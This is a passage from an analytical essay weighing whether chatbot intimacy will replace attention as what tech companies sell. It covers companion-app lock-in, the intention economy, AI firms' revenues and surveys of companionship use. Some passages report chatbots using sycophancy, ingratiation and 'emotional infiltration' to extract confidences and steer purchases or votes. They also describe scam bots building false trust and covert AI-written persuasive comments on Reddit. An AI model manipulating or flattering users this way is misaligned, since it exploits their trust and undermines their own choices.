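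By now he would lose something by leaving, because a rival chatbot would know nothing about the manager, and he might also miss the old one. In early 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play from the app. Muldoon and Parke report that some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums about Replika felt they had to post suicide prevention information. That is strong evidence that those users were attached, but it doesn't show how many of them would have stayed with Replika if a cheaper rival had come along. The best evidence would be whether attached users stay even when they can take the chatbot's memories to another company, since that would show the bond is keeping them rather than the stored information.

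Finally, the company can earn money from him by charging him, showing him ads or steering what he buys. If it charges him, the case needs evidence that people pay more as they grow more attached, and not just because the paid version has better features. Ads would support the case if closeness led to more hours of use or a higher price per ad. Steering is the hardest to show, because it requires evidence that he bought something he otherwise wouldn't have, and did so because he felt close to the chatbot.

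A company can stay in business even if few users get to the end of this chain, since apps that are free to start generally depend on a minority who pay. Replacing attention is much harder, because almost everyone who opens Instagram sees an ad, whether or not they feel anything about the app.

### What is sold, and what happens to attention

The writers agree less about what the company ends up selling. Bozdağ, whose examples range from healthcare to "grief tech" (such as chatbots that imitate the dead), thinks it is personal and emotional data. Bozdağ therefore proposes that the law treat emotional data as intellectual property, and that people get more control over it through blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single company runs. Bozdağ hopes for a "responsible intimacy economy" and doesn't want to abolish the market.

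Stein would presumably object that owning your data is little comfort if you have lost the ability to get on with other people. He and the Center describe companies as exploiting the bond itself, whereas Søgaard and colleagues think companies use the bond to gain what is valuable, influence over people's choices.

If Bozdağ is right, there should be a trade in emotional information, and there is some evidence of one. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which they say found that over 90% sold user data to third parties. But internet companies have long sold personal data, and much of the demand comes from advertisers who want to target their ads. This trade could therefore grow a lot without anything replacing the attention economy.

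They also disagree about whether intimacy is replacing attention. Bozdağ describes a paradigm shift from an attention economy to an intimacy economy. Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data, says in its newsletter that the attention economy "won't vanish" and expects attention and intimacy to fuse. Turkle has described it both ways. In Harvard Gazette's *lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), she said that companies design chatbots to keep people happily engaged and that simulated empathy is just a means to that end. On that view, companies use intimacy to hold attention. But according to the publisher's summary of her *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), social media came for our attention and AI is now "coming for our capacity for attachment".

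The idea of a fusion is the most plausible. Daniel Barcay, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, told Project Liberty in October 2025 that people will end up using whichever chatbot seems to understand them best. This is a plausible account of how companies will win users, but it leaves open how they will make money from them. Barcay thought at the time that the incentives around chatbots could still be changed for another 12 to 18 months. A few months later, OpenAI was selling ads in ChatGPT.

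Muldoon and Parke also cite an estimate that fits intimacy merging with the attention business better than replacing it. The investment firm Ark Invest estimated that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could raise their income fivefold. In that case, 12 of every 15 cents would come from advertisers. Muldoon and Parke present this as a warning about where companion apps are heading. It also implies that companies could earn far more from showing users ads within the relationship than from charging them for it.

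They also differ about which products count. Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose assistants because they think the financial incentives behind them are markedly different. The Danish professors and the Center include them. The wider version is harder to prove but matters more, since it is difficult to see how companion apps alone could overtake advertising.

### Why radio didn't do this first

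Broadcasters sold closeness long before chatbots existed, and advertising survived. Anyone who thinks intimacy is replacing attention has to explain why it would happen now.

They answer that chatbots give each person an individual reply at very low cost. Companies used to have to choose closeness that was either cheap or personal. A radio host could reach millions of people, but only by saying the same words to all of them. Tupperware parties in the 1950s were personal, because the hostess invited women she knew and they bought partly to please her, but they reached one living room at a time. A chatbot can hold a different conversation with everyone at once. The blog post *AI friends too cheap to meter* says that intimacy, like information, now costs almost nothing to supply. At Ark Invest's estimate of three cents an hour in revenue, a company has to provide the conversation for less than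 that or lose money, and no human listener would work for so little.

This is a good explanation for the timing, but if one company can supply simulated friendship cheaply, so can its rivals, and competition should make it hard to charge much for it.

These writers' best reply is probably that a new chatbot friend is easy to replace, but a rival can't easily reproduce two years of conversations. People may watch fifty strangers in an evening, but most confide in very few people. If they treat chatbots the same way, each person will have room for only one or two, and companies would have good reason to compete for those places. If people instead keep several chatbot friends and switch between them as they do between video apps, that reason mostly disappears.

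## The case that attention keeps its place

Even if people have room for only one or two chatbot friends, talking to them still takes time, which is what the attention economy already sells. Someone who doubts Harari's thesis can therefore accept that people grow attached to chatbots but question whether that attachment changes what companies earn money from.

### The same hours

A sceptic would say that simulated intimacy is a new way to win people's time, as autoplay once was, and that Harari is wrong to see it as a new economy.

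Closeness also can't begin until somebody is listening. A reader, MarkW, made this point in May 2023 in the comments under Econlib's article on Harari's essay. Harari feared that AI would mass-produce political content. MarkW replied that such content had never been scarce, since millions of people write it for free: "Attention is scarce, not text." MarkW doesn't answer calls from unknown numbers and wondered how a bot would start a conversation. If bots began calling in large numbers, presumably everybody would stop answering.

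Another reader, Dylan, was at the time texting with a scammer who had pretended to reach a wrong number. Dylan was playing along out of curiosity. Such scammers often chat for weeks or months to build trust before they ask for money. That takes a lot of human labour, some of it close to slavery according to a Vice report that Dylan mentioned. A chatbot could do the same work and use everything the victim had told it to tailor the pitch.

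The scam is a real business that earns money from closeness without selling advertising. The hours of chat are an expense for the scammer, and the victim's trust brings in the money. But the scammer still needs someone to reply to the first message, so MarkW's point also stands. That point matters less for the big chatbots, because people open them on their own. This gives an advantage to companies whose apps people already use every day, several of which grew large by selling attention.

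The argument from time can prove too much. A haircut also takes an hour of someone's attention, but nobody thinks hairdressers belong to the attention economy. If every use of time counted, nothing could ever replace attention, whatever happened to advertising. The argument has to be about who pays, and a subscriber to an ad-free companion app pays for companionship, with no advertiser involved.

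Time is also a poor measure of influence. A family doctor may get twenty minutes of a patient's attention in a year and still have more say over which pills the patient takes than any advertiser does. Or suppose a woman spends ten minutes asking a chatbot about dishwashers and buys the $800 model it recommends, and the seller pays the chatbot's owner a 5% commission, or $40. A video app that earns 40 cents an hour from ads would need her to watch for 100 hours to earn as much. But a review site can also earn a commission from readers who feel nothing for it, so the $40 supports Harari only to the extent that she bought the dishwasher because she felt close to the chatbot.

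The argument from time works much better against apps that earn little per hour. If someone moved an hour a day from that video app to a companion app, the companion app would gain about three cents in subscriptions, at Ark Invest's estimate, and the video app would lose 40 cents. Most of the revenue from that hour would disappear.

Harari seems to think his own attention is worth protecting. Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, reports that he doesn't use a smartphone, to conserve his "time and attention". He also meditates for two hours a day and spends a month or more each year on retreat. His habits aren't evidence about markets, but he is evidently behaving as though companies were still competing for attention.

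### What happens when friendship is cheap

Harari also supplied the premise for an argument about price. In the mid-2026 talk transcribed in *The next 50 years*, he said that when a resource becomes abundant and cheap, the bottleneck moves somewhere else. He said cheap energy had this effect during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is now making intelligence cheap. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, and he expects the new bottleneck to be wisdom, the ability to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

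He didn't apply this to intimacy, but it seems to apply there too. Language models make patient, friendly conversation cheap, just as they do problem-solving, and competition should push its price close to the cost of the computing. Simon's point about information would then hold for simulated friends, and people's time for them would be scarce.

Someone who accepts Harari's thesis could use the same rule to name a different bottleneck, such as trust. Harari has called trust the world's most important asset, and it may stay scarce however many friendly chatbots there are. His rule is a good reason to expect friendly conversation to be cheap, but we can't tell from it what will be expensive.

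The price of simulated connection depends partly on who can build the models. Pierre Lemieux, the economist who wrote the Econlib article, noted that training GPT-4 may have cost $100 million and thought that costs were rising faster than the models' intelligence. If so, a few rich companies might face little competition and could keep prices up. Dylan replied with a link to a document, purportedly from inside Google, and said the new consensus was that open-source developers were doing better work at a tenth of the cost.

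That was too optimistic, since open models still trail the best closed ones by some months. The gap probably matters little for companionship, because a chatbot doesn't need to prove theorems to ask about someone's day. More importantly, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A small company can build a companion on such a model without paying for the training, and its main costs are then running the model and finding users.

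Lemieux quoted Harari's claim that bots could form intimate relationships with people without disputing it, and called the idea that people might fall for bots as male turkeys fall for hen decoys "intriguing". He objected to Harari's remedy, an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new AI tools. He thought a state that controlled AI would be more likely to use it against disobedient citizens than to protect them, and that the danger was much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments could all share the technology. His argument is about power, but the outcome he preferred, with AI in many hands, is also the one in which simulated intimacy would be cheapest.

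A low price hurts a company that sells friendship, but it helps anyone who uses friendship to get something else. If months of affectionate texting cost a few dollars, Dylan's scammer would benefit, and so would a government that wanted to befriend voters. The price argument is therefore quite strong against the idea that simulated intimacy will become a huge product in its own right, but it doesn't weaken Harari's political warning and, if anything, makes it more worrying.

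### What one particular friend is worth

The best reply to the price argument is that people want a particular friend. A widower isn't consoled by knowing that his city has many other women his wife's age. If users become attached to a chatbot in a similar way, cheap alternatives will have little appeal to them, and the chatbot's owner can charge more than a newcomer could.

An invented example shows how much more. Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion for two years. Computing for each user costs $2 a month, and rivals that are otherwise just as good charge exactly that. If she left, she would have to explain her whole life to a new chatbot, and she would pay $40 once to avoid doing so. She would also lose the old chatbot's particular manner, which is worth another $20 to her. If she expects to use a companion for 20 more months, that $60 comes to $3 a month. Her company can then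 charge her up to $5 a month before it makes sense for her to leave:

highest price = rival's price + (loss from leaving ÷ months of expected use)

Now suppose she can take the chatbot's memory of her to a rival. She no longer loses the $40 by switching, and the remaining $20 comes to $1 a month, so the highest price falls to $3. If she can't take the memory but rivals can run the same model with the same character instructions, they can reproduce the manner. She then loses only the $40 by switching, and the highest price is $4. With both changes, she loses nothing by switching, and the price falls to the cost of computing.

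| Highest monthly price | Memory stays with the company | User can take the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only her company can run the model | $5 | $3 |
| Rivals can run the same model | $4 | $2 |

Open-weight models make it likely that some rival will charge close to the cost of computing, though its chatbot may have a different manner. If a user's current companion also runs on an open-weight model, a rival that obtains the instructions defining the character can copy its manner too. A company that wanted to keep its pricing power would therefore train its own model, or heavily modify an open one, and make the companion's memory of the user hard to export.

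Portable memory might do less than the example implies. Replika's users grieved when its maker changed how the app behaved, though the same company still ran it. Those users seem to have cared a great deal about the app's manner, which an exported file of memories wouldn't have restored. Some people might also refuse to accept a perfect copy as the same friend. The company would then keep some power over price even in the bottom right of the table, and the sceptics would be wrong about those users.

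Portability has lowered prices before. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free 800 numbers when they changed phone companies, and the economist Brian Viard later found that AT&T and MCI cut their toll-free prices in response. Before the change, a business that had printed its number on every van and catalogue was in a similar position to the woman with the two-year-old AI companion, though probably without the emotional attachment.

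Even where a company can charge $5, it may not keep the extra $3. New users aren't yet attached to a companion, so companies can compete for them on equal terms. A company that expects to collect an extra $60 from each user later can afford to spend up to $60 on free months or advertising to win that user now. Economists call this "bargains then rip-offs." Companion apps that buy ads on Instagram or TikTok would pay part of what they earn from intimacy to companies that sell attention.

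The company could also use her reluctance to leave by keeping the price at $2 and showing her ads. At $10 per thousand ads, showing her 300 a month, or ten a day, would bring in the same $3. If she minds ten ads a day less than she minds paying $3, the company could show her more than ten and earn more than $3. So even if the reply about particular relationships is entirely right, the company can still sell attention. A company whose users wouldn't leave, but which still made more profit by charging them than by advertising to them, would count against the sceptics.

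### Whether people will value each other more

Another argument is that if simulated friendship becomes cheap, people may value an evening with an actual friend more highly, because the friend gives up an evening to be there. Something similar happened with music. In 2002 David Bowie predicted that recorded music would become like running water or electricity, and advised other musicians to prepare for a lot of touring, because live performance was the one thing nobody could copy. Recordings did become very cheap, and concert tickets became much more expensive.

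This is plausible for some people, but valuing something more doesn't mean using it more. Handmade furniture is more prestigious than it was before factories existed, but most people sit on factory-made chairs. Harari has a general reason to expect the imitation to win. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he says that "truth is costly, fiction is cheap", and that most of the world's information is junk. He added in the mid-2026 talk that fiction can be as simple and flattering as people like, so it tends to beat the truth unless institutions work to defend the truth. He was talking about information, but a chatbot friend is also cheap, simple and flattering, while human friends are often none of these.

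Even a critic who thinks Harari exaggerates accepts part of this. Splice Today's *Yuval Noah Harari cries wolf in his new book on AI* grants that people might prefer "the one-sided intimacy of conversations with bland, accepting bots" and give human relationships less than they deserve. Turkle similarly worries that people start to judge their friends by a chatbot's standards. Recordings, by contrast, don't usually leave concertgoers disappointed in how a singer treats them.

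The concert comparison also assumes that people can tell the original from the copy. Harari said in *The next 50 years* that people on social media often have no idea whether a message comes from a human or an AI. If so, a kind message from a stranger is worth less to the reader even when a human wrote it, because the reader can't be sure. Imitations would then make friendship between strangers online less valuable and meeting in person more valuable. That would be a problem for the sceptics' case, since social networks attract much of the attention they sell with messages and posts from other people.

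Even if people did spend more time together, companies in the attention economy might not profit. Most friendship isn't for sale, and other industries sell much of what is, such as a therapist's hour or a table at a restaurant. Friends might use Facebook to arrange to meet, then look at it less while together. The argument gives some reason to doubt that simulated intimacy will dominate, but not much reason to think attention will.

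### Complaints about Harari's method

Harari's reviewers have mostly criticised how he argues in general, so their complaints apply only indirectly to this thesis. Immerwahr, a historian reviewing *Nexus* for *The Atlantic*, jokes that Harari is Silicon Valley's ideal of a chatbot, because he raids libraries, finds the patterns and reduces history to bullet points. The Week quotes the same review's remark about Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications" and its compliment that he writes well about humanity as a whole.

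The phrase "from attention to intimacy" may oversimplify. It describes a change in all of human life in four words, while the price of a companion app depends on details such as whether users can export a file. But simplifications can be right, so a general habit of making them is only a reason to check this one.

A Taipei Times review of *Nexus* (2024) makes the complaint most relevant to a claim about business. The reviewer thinks Harari makes a strong case for treating algorithms as agents that act for themselves, but finds "curious blind spots" in the book, and considers them odd in a critique of a technology that companies develop largely for profit. Harari's thesis about intimacy has a similar gap, because he says almost nothing about revenue.

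Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* objects that he skips inconvenient details to fit complex events into neat episodes, and that he "stacks the deck in favor of AI and against human agency". The sceptics' economic arguments depend on people exercising that agency. Competition lowers prices only if users compare chatbots and are willing to leave, and human company gains value only if people notice what the imitation lacks. Harari could fairly answer that people were always free to close Facebook too, and that many who wished they used it less kept scrolling. Their reluctance to leave made Facebook's owner rich, though the money came from advertising.

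## The case that intentions or paid work will matter more

Something that has little to do with closeness could also replace attention as what companies compete for. Technology companies might earn more from knowing what people are about to do, or from charging customers for work such as writing software.

The Cambridge researchers Chaudhary and Penn predict an intention economy in *Beware the Intention Economy*, a short article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* of December 2024. They use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite of what the technology writer Doc Searls had meant by it. According to IAPP's *Searls* (2012), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, Searls expected customers to own and control their data, so that companies would no longer need to collect it. For example, a traveller in that market could announce that she needs a hotel in Lisbon, and hotels would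 compete for her. In the market Chaudhary and Penn predict, a company would work out that she will need a hotel and sell that information.

### What counts as an intention

The article's abstract, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), describes a marketplace for "behavioral and psychological data that signals intent". Someone might reveal her plans explicitly, by saying she is flying to Lisbon in September, or implicitly, by asking how toddlers cope with long flights. The plans range from choosing a hotel to choosing a political candidate.

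Chaudhary and Penn distinguish the intention economy from existing advertising mostly by time. An advertiser can already buy attention in the present, through a real-time auction, or in the future, by renting a billboard for next month. A language model would also let advertisers bid on a possible future, as in their example of the overworked user and the cinema ticket. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the article, they summarize the intention economy as the attention economy "plotted in time". Chaudhary expects persistent intentions to be the most profitable.

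The model would ask about a person's plans, infer what they left unsaid, and forecast when they will act. It could then steer the decision by choosing words to suit the person's age, politics, vocabulary and taste for flattery. Meanwhile, a broker would take bids from advertisers, other businesses or political organisations. Chaudhary and Penn think this could influence not only what people want but also "what they want to want", a phrase they take from the writer James Williams. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Ordinary advertising appeals to the craving, but Chaudhary and Penn fear that chatbots could influence the wish to quit.

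Chaudhary and Penn admit that in 2024 all this was "more aspiration than reality". Their evidence consists of hints from technology companies. In 2023 OpenAI asked for "data that expresses human intention", and a product director at Shopify, which makes software for online shops, talked about chatbots getting "the user's intent". Nvidia's chief executive has spoken of using language models to figure out intention and desire. Chaudhary and Penn also point to two Meta projects: Intentonomy, a dataset for research on understanding people's intent, and CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy by predicting what other players will do and persuading them. Apple's App Intents, a framework that connects apps to Siri, includes ways to predict what a user may do next.

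Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI was asking for long pieces of writing and conversations to train its models on. In Apple's framework, an "intent" is an action an app can carry out, like ordering a coffee. An assistant that couldn't tell what people wanted would be useless, so nearly every AI company will eventually say it is working on intent. An auction in which companies bid for people's plans would be much better evidence.

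Conversable Economist only partly accepts that the idea is new, noting that Vance Packard described how businesses manipulate desires in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957. Search advertising is probably a bigger problem for the claim that it's new. Someone who types "hotels in Lisbon" has stated an intention, and Google has sold ads against such queries since 2000. Naughton (2026), in *Big tech profited from our attention*, an *Observer* column about Chaudhary and Penn's idea, notes that Google still gets most of its revenue from search. If search ads count as part of the intention economy, it is 25 years old and already enormous; otherwise, the new part must be how early a chatbot detects a plan and how much information it collects.

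### A hotel in Lisbon

Suppose a woman mentions to a chatbot in March that her sister is getting married in Lisbon in September. The chatbot asks who is going, and she tells it about a toddler and a budget. From other conversations it infers that she books late and hates stairs. Software predicts she will look for a hotel in June. The owner of a hotel with a lift and a cot wins an auction for the chatbot's recommendation, and in June the chatbot asks about the wedding and recommends that hotel.

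How much would the hotel pay? Say it would make $300 profit on her stay. If one in 50,000 people who see its ad on Instagram books because of it, each showing is worth 0.6 cents to the hotel. Now say there was a 10% chance that the woman would have found and booked this hotel anyway, and the recommendation raises that to 40%. The hotel gains an extra 30% chance of $300, so the recommendation is worth up to $90:

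most a seller would pay = profit on the sale × rise in the chance of a sale

The forecast matters because few Instagram users are going to Lisbon. But a forecast alone earns the hotel nothing. If the woman was certain to book there anyway, even a perfect forecast would be worthless unless the hotel used it to charge her more.

If she felt close to the chatbot, and that closeness raised the chance to 50% instead of 40%, the recommendation would be worth $120 by the same calculation. It would be worth $90 without the closeness, so intimacy would account for $30 of the price.

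### Whether the user has to feel close

Chaudhary and Penn seem to think that closeness matters a good deal, since their abstract lists sycophancy, ingratiation and "emotional infiltration" among the methods. Mishra (2025), in *The Hammer Shapes the Mind*, goes further, saying that artificial intimacy "aligns perfectly with the mechanics of the intention economy". On this account, a flattering chatbot gets people to talk more, so it can model their intentions better and steer them more easily. Naughton similarly thinks that chatbots' sycophantic style builds rapport and trust, so that people talk unguardedly and a model can infer private facts about them. This also gets around restrictions on cookies, the small files that advertisers use to track people between websites.

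But the woman going to Lisbon told the chatbot no more than she would have told a travel agent. Some of the critics' examples also suggest that closeness is often unnecessary. Naughton cites a 2015 study by David Stillwell and colleagues, which found that people's digital footprints gave a more accurate picture of their personalities than their friends and families did. People left those footprints without forming an attachment to anything. Mishra describes University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. The comments, which readers thought came from strangers, were up to six times as persuasive as human ones.

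Closeness probably matters more for information people wouldn't give a travel agent. If the woman is going to the wedding alone because her marriage is failing, that is worth money to a divorce lawyer and an estate agent, but she may confide it only to something she trusts. Closeness may also matter for changing what people want to want. Most shopping requires neither confidences nor changed desires, so an assistant that people find merely useful could collect much of the commercial value in intentions. The intention economy is therefore a rival to Harari's thesis, though its critics tend to describe the two together.

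### What happened when ChatGPT became a shop

OpenAI has tried several ways of turning plans into purchases. In autumn 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT, and said merchants would pay a small fee on each purchase. Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that shoppers completed purchases in ChatGPT only about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. By March 2026 Walmart had dropped the feature. Instead, it put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and processed the sales through its own system.

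The comparison wasn't a randomised trial, and people who click through to a shop may already be more likely to buy. Still, Walmart could see the figures in detail and chose to leave. Even if ChatGPT correctly identified what a shopper wanted, it could still be a worse place to buy it than a familiar website with a saved address and a half-full basket.

OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout and by March had redesigned how people find and compare products in ChatGPT, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). In June it was preparing a version of ChatGPT that included other companies' apps. Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) mentions Booking.com as one of them. Booking.com charges hotels a commission, so a chat about Lisbon could well earn a commission for Booking.com rather than OpenAI.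 The same month, Visa began building its payment network into ChatGPT, as ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026) reported. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described a new Business Hub, where verified firms manage their profiles, and separate agents that answer customers' questions for some American online businesses.

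Two days after that report, OpenAI returned to payments with *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announced a way for its AI agents to pay by card without seeing the card's details. The Wallet began with American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of the more expensive plans. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, but some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites.

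OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases, according to a CNBC report cited in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). For now, the Wallet is closer to Searls's intention economy than to Chaudhary and Penn's, because the subscriber, not the seller, pays for the agent. A commission would change that, since OpenAI would earn more when the agent bought more or bought from shops that paid a higher rate. The fingerprint scan is good protection against theft, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from steering the woman towards a particular hotel in Lisbon, because she would approve the booking without knowing which hotels had been left out.

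Some forecasts go far beyond the current market. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* imagines a trade in people's emerging uncertainties, "packaged as derivatives". In late 2026, OpenAI was still looking for a method retailers would accept for selling people ordinary goods. Its closest thing to a working market in intentions was pay-per-click ads in ChatGPT, which look a lot like search advertising.

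### Selling work

Much better figures support the case for paid work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s report on the company's filing for a stock market listing, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about a third of what Meta took in during the third quarter of 2025.

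Most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article about the same filing in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, reports that Anthropic made $13.06 billion from metered use and $3.22 billion from subscriptions in the first half of the year. The subscriptions include company plans, so individual subscribers brought in less than a fifth of revenue, and possibly much less. Anthropic calls these individuals "prosumers", meaning people who subscribe to AI tools for knowledge work. If that word is accurate, even they mostly want help with work.

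Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 over twelve months, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). People on its plan for large organisations who didn't use its coding tool, Claude Code, spent an average of under $75 a month. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, up to roughly $1,500, 极客公园 reports. Ark Invest estimates that companion apps earn three cents an hour, so someone who talked to one for two hours every day would bring in $1.80 a month.

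That comparison makes coding look more lucrative than it is, because an agent that writes and tests software for hours uses far more computing than a chat does. A company short of computing power needs to know its revenue per unit of computing, which the figures for spending per user don't measure. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so high revenue from work doesn't guarantee a profit. But its customers are plainly willing to pay, and a bank can buy code from Claude without anyone feeling an emotional connection to it.

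OpenAI started with consumers but has also moved toward business customers. At the beginning of 2026, about 60% of its revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by August, months earlier than the company expected. In July alone, consumer revenue grew 20% and business revenue grew 32%. 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in November that businesses brought in more than half of revenue.

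Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. If businesses account for half, they pay about $25 billion. The reported split doesn't separate ChatGPT subscriptions from advertising. Nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, according to Inquisitr, and some of them are presumably paying partly for companionship. OpenAI told employees in December to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). That could mean more business customers, but also more ads per user.

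None of this directly refutes Harari, because his claim is about what companies want from ordinary people, and a bank's software budget was never part of the attention economy. Paid work could become the largest AI business even if intimacy overtook attention on people's phones. But the figures weaken the idea that AI companies will have to sell intimacy to pay for their models. They also give a company with limited computing power a reason to use it to serve programmers before lonely people.

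Consumers still matter to this business. Anthropic counts the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense, 极客公园 reports, and the company says that free access is largely a way to build familiarity and habits. Someone who likes Claude at home may ask for it at the office, in which case fondness for a chatbot helps sell it for work, though a company's purchasing department will also look at the price. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, and rivals have been cutting their prices too. If that continues, customers who stay because they are fond of a chatbot may become more attractive.

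## How many people use chatbots for company, and whether it replaces human company

Estimates of how much people use chatbots for company range from under 0.5% to 72%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The high figures are shares of people who have ever done it, and the low ones are shares of all the messages or conversations an assistant handles.

### What people say in surveys

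*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Robb and Mann's report for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about media, describes a survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. The questionnaire described these as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and included the use of ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. Of the teenagers surveyed, 72% had tried one at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

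The 72% is probably too high. Michael Robb told Education Week (2025) that some of the teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary assistants, despite the survey's definition. That would fit with the 46% who said they saw AI companions as tools or programs. Only a third used them for social interaction or relationships. That third includes the 18% who practised conversation, the 12% who wanted emotional support, the 9% who had a chatbot as a friend or best friend and the 8% who flirted with one. Users could pick up to three reasons for talking to a companion, and they mostly chose entertainment and curiosity. Fewer than one in ten said it helped them feel less lonely.

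A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked American teenagers about chatbots in general for *How Teens Use and View AI*. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, found that 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Both surveys therefore give 12% when the question names a purpose, although their wording differs a little and the exact match must be partly luck.

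Surveys that ask a broader question get higher figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of children aged 9 to 17 who use AI, or about 32% of all children that age, have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of the AI users do so daily. The 37% could include a girl who once asked ChatGPT what to say after a row with a friend.

The most useful survey of adults is Pew's from February 2026, because it asks about companionship separately. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8% of chatbot users ever use one "for companionship" and 20% "for emotional support or advice". About half of adults don't use chatbots, so these are 4% (around 11 million people) and 10% of all American adults. Emotional support is a more common use among the young, with one in five adults under 30 saying they get it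 from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* gives a far higher figure than Pew's 10%. In a December 2025 survey for George Mason University, 53.6% of the 507 respondents said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% said they did so every day. Chance could move the result of a survey this size by four or five points, far too little to explain the gap. The wording may explain some of it, since someone who asks for a meal plan during a bad week is arguably managing stress. Pew's figure is the better guide because its sample was ten times larger and its question is closer to Harari's subject.

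### What the companies' logs record

OpenAI and Anthropic can also look at what people type, which doesn't depend on memory or candour. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025. Nobody had to read the messages, because a model sorted them. It read each message together with the ten before it and assigned it to one of 24 topics, as co-author David Deming explains in his newsletter, forklightning. Only 1.9% of messages were classed as relationships and personal reflection. Games and role-play accounted for another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

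Deming contrasts this with a *Harvard Business Review* article that used posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora to rank therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. People are much more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking it to fix a recipe, so forum posts don't reliably show how common either is.

But the 1.9% has its own bias, because each message could go under only one topic. The model that sorted the messages could reasonably have put a request to improve a letter to an estranged brother under writing. The researchers also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts one of these categories, "Expressing", at 11% of usage and describes it as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play. Some of that is surely a form of company, though much of it is presumably just play.

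Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew on about 4.5 million conversations. The researchers removed those in which people were writing stories or other content, then looked for "affective" conversations, in which people came to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. These made up 2.9% of the total. Most were requests for advice or coaching, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the total. The researchers noticed that long conversations about a problem sometimes turned into companionship, though the user hadn't come for that.

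Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so people who want it have good reason to use other chatbots. The company warns that patterns may be very different on apps built for companionship.

| Source | Who or what was counted | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers, spring 2025 | AI companions, or an assistant used as one | 72% ever, 13% daily |
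| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers, autumn 2025 | Chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% ever |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | AI for discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users ever, 5% daily |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Chatbots for companionship | 8% of chatbot users, 4% of adults |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages, to July 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
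| Anthropic | About 4.5 million Claude conversations, 2025 | Companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% of conversations |

### One user in five, one message in fifty

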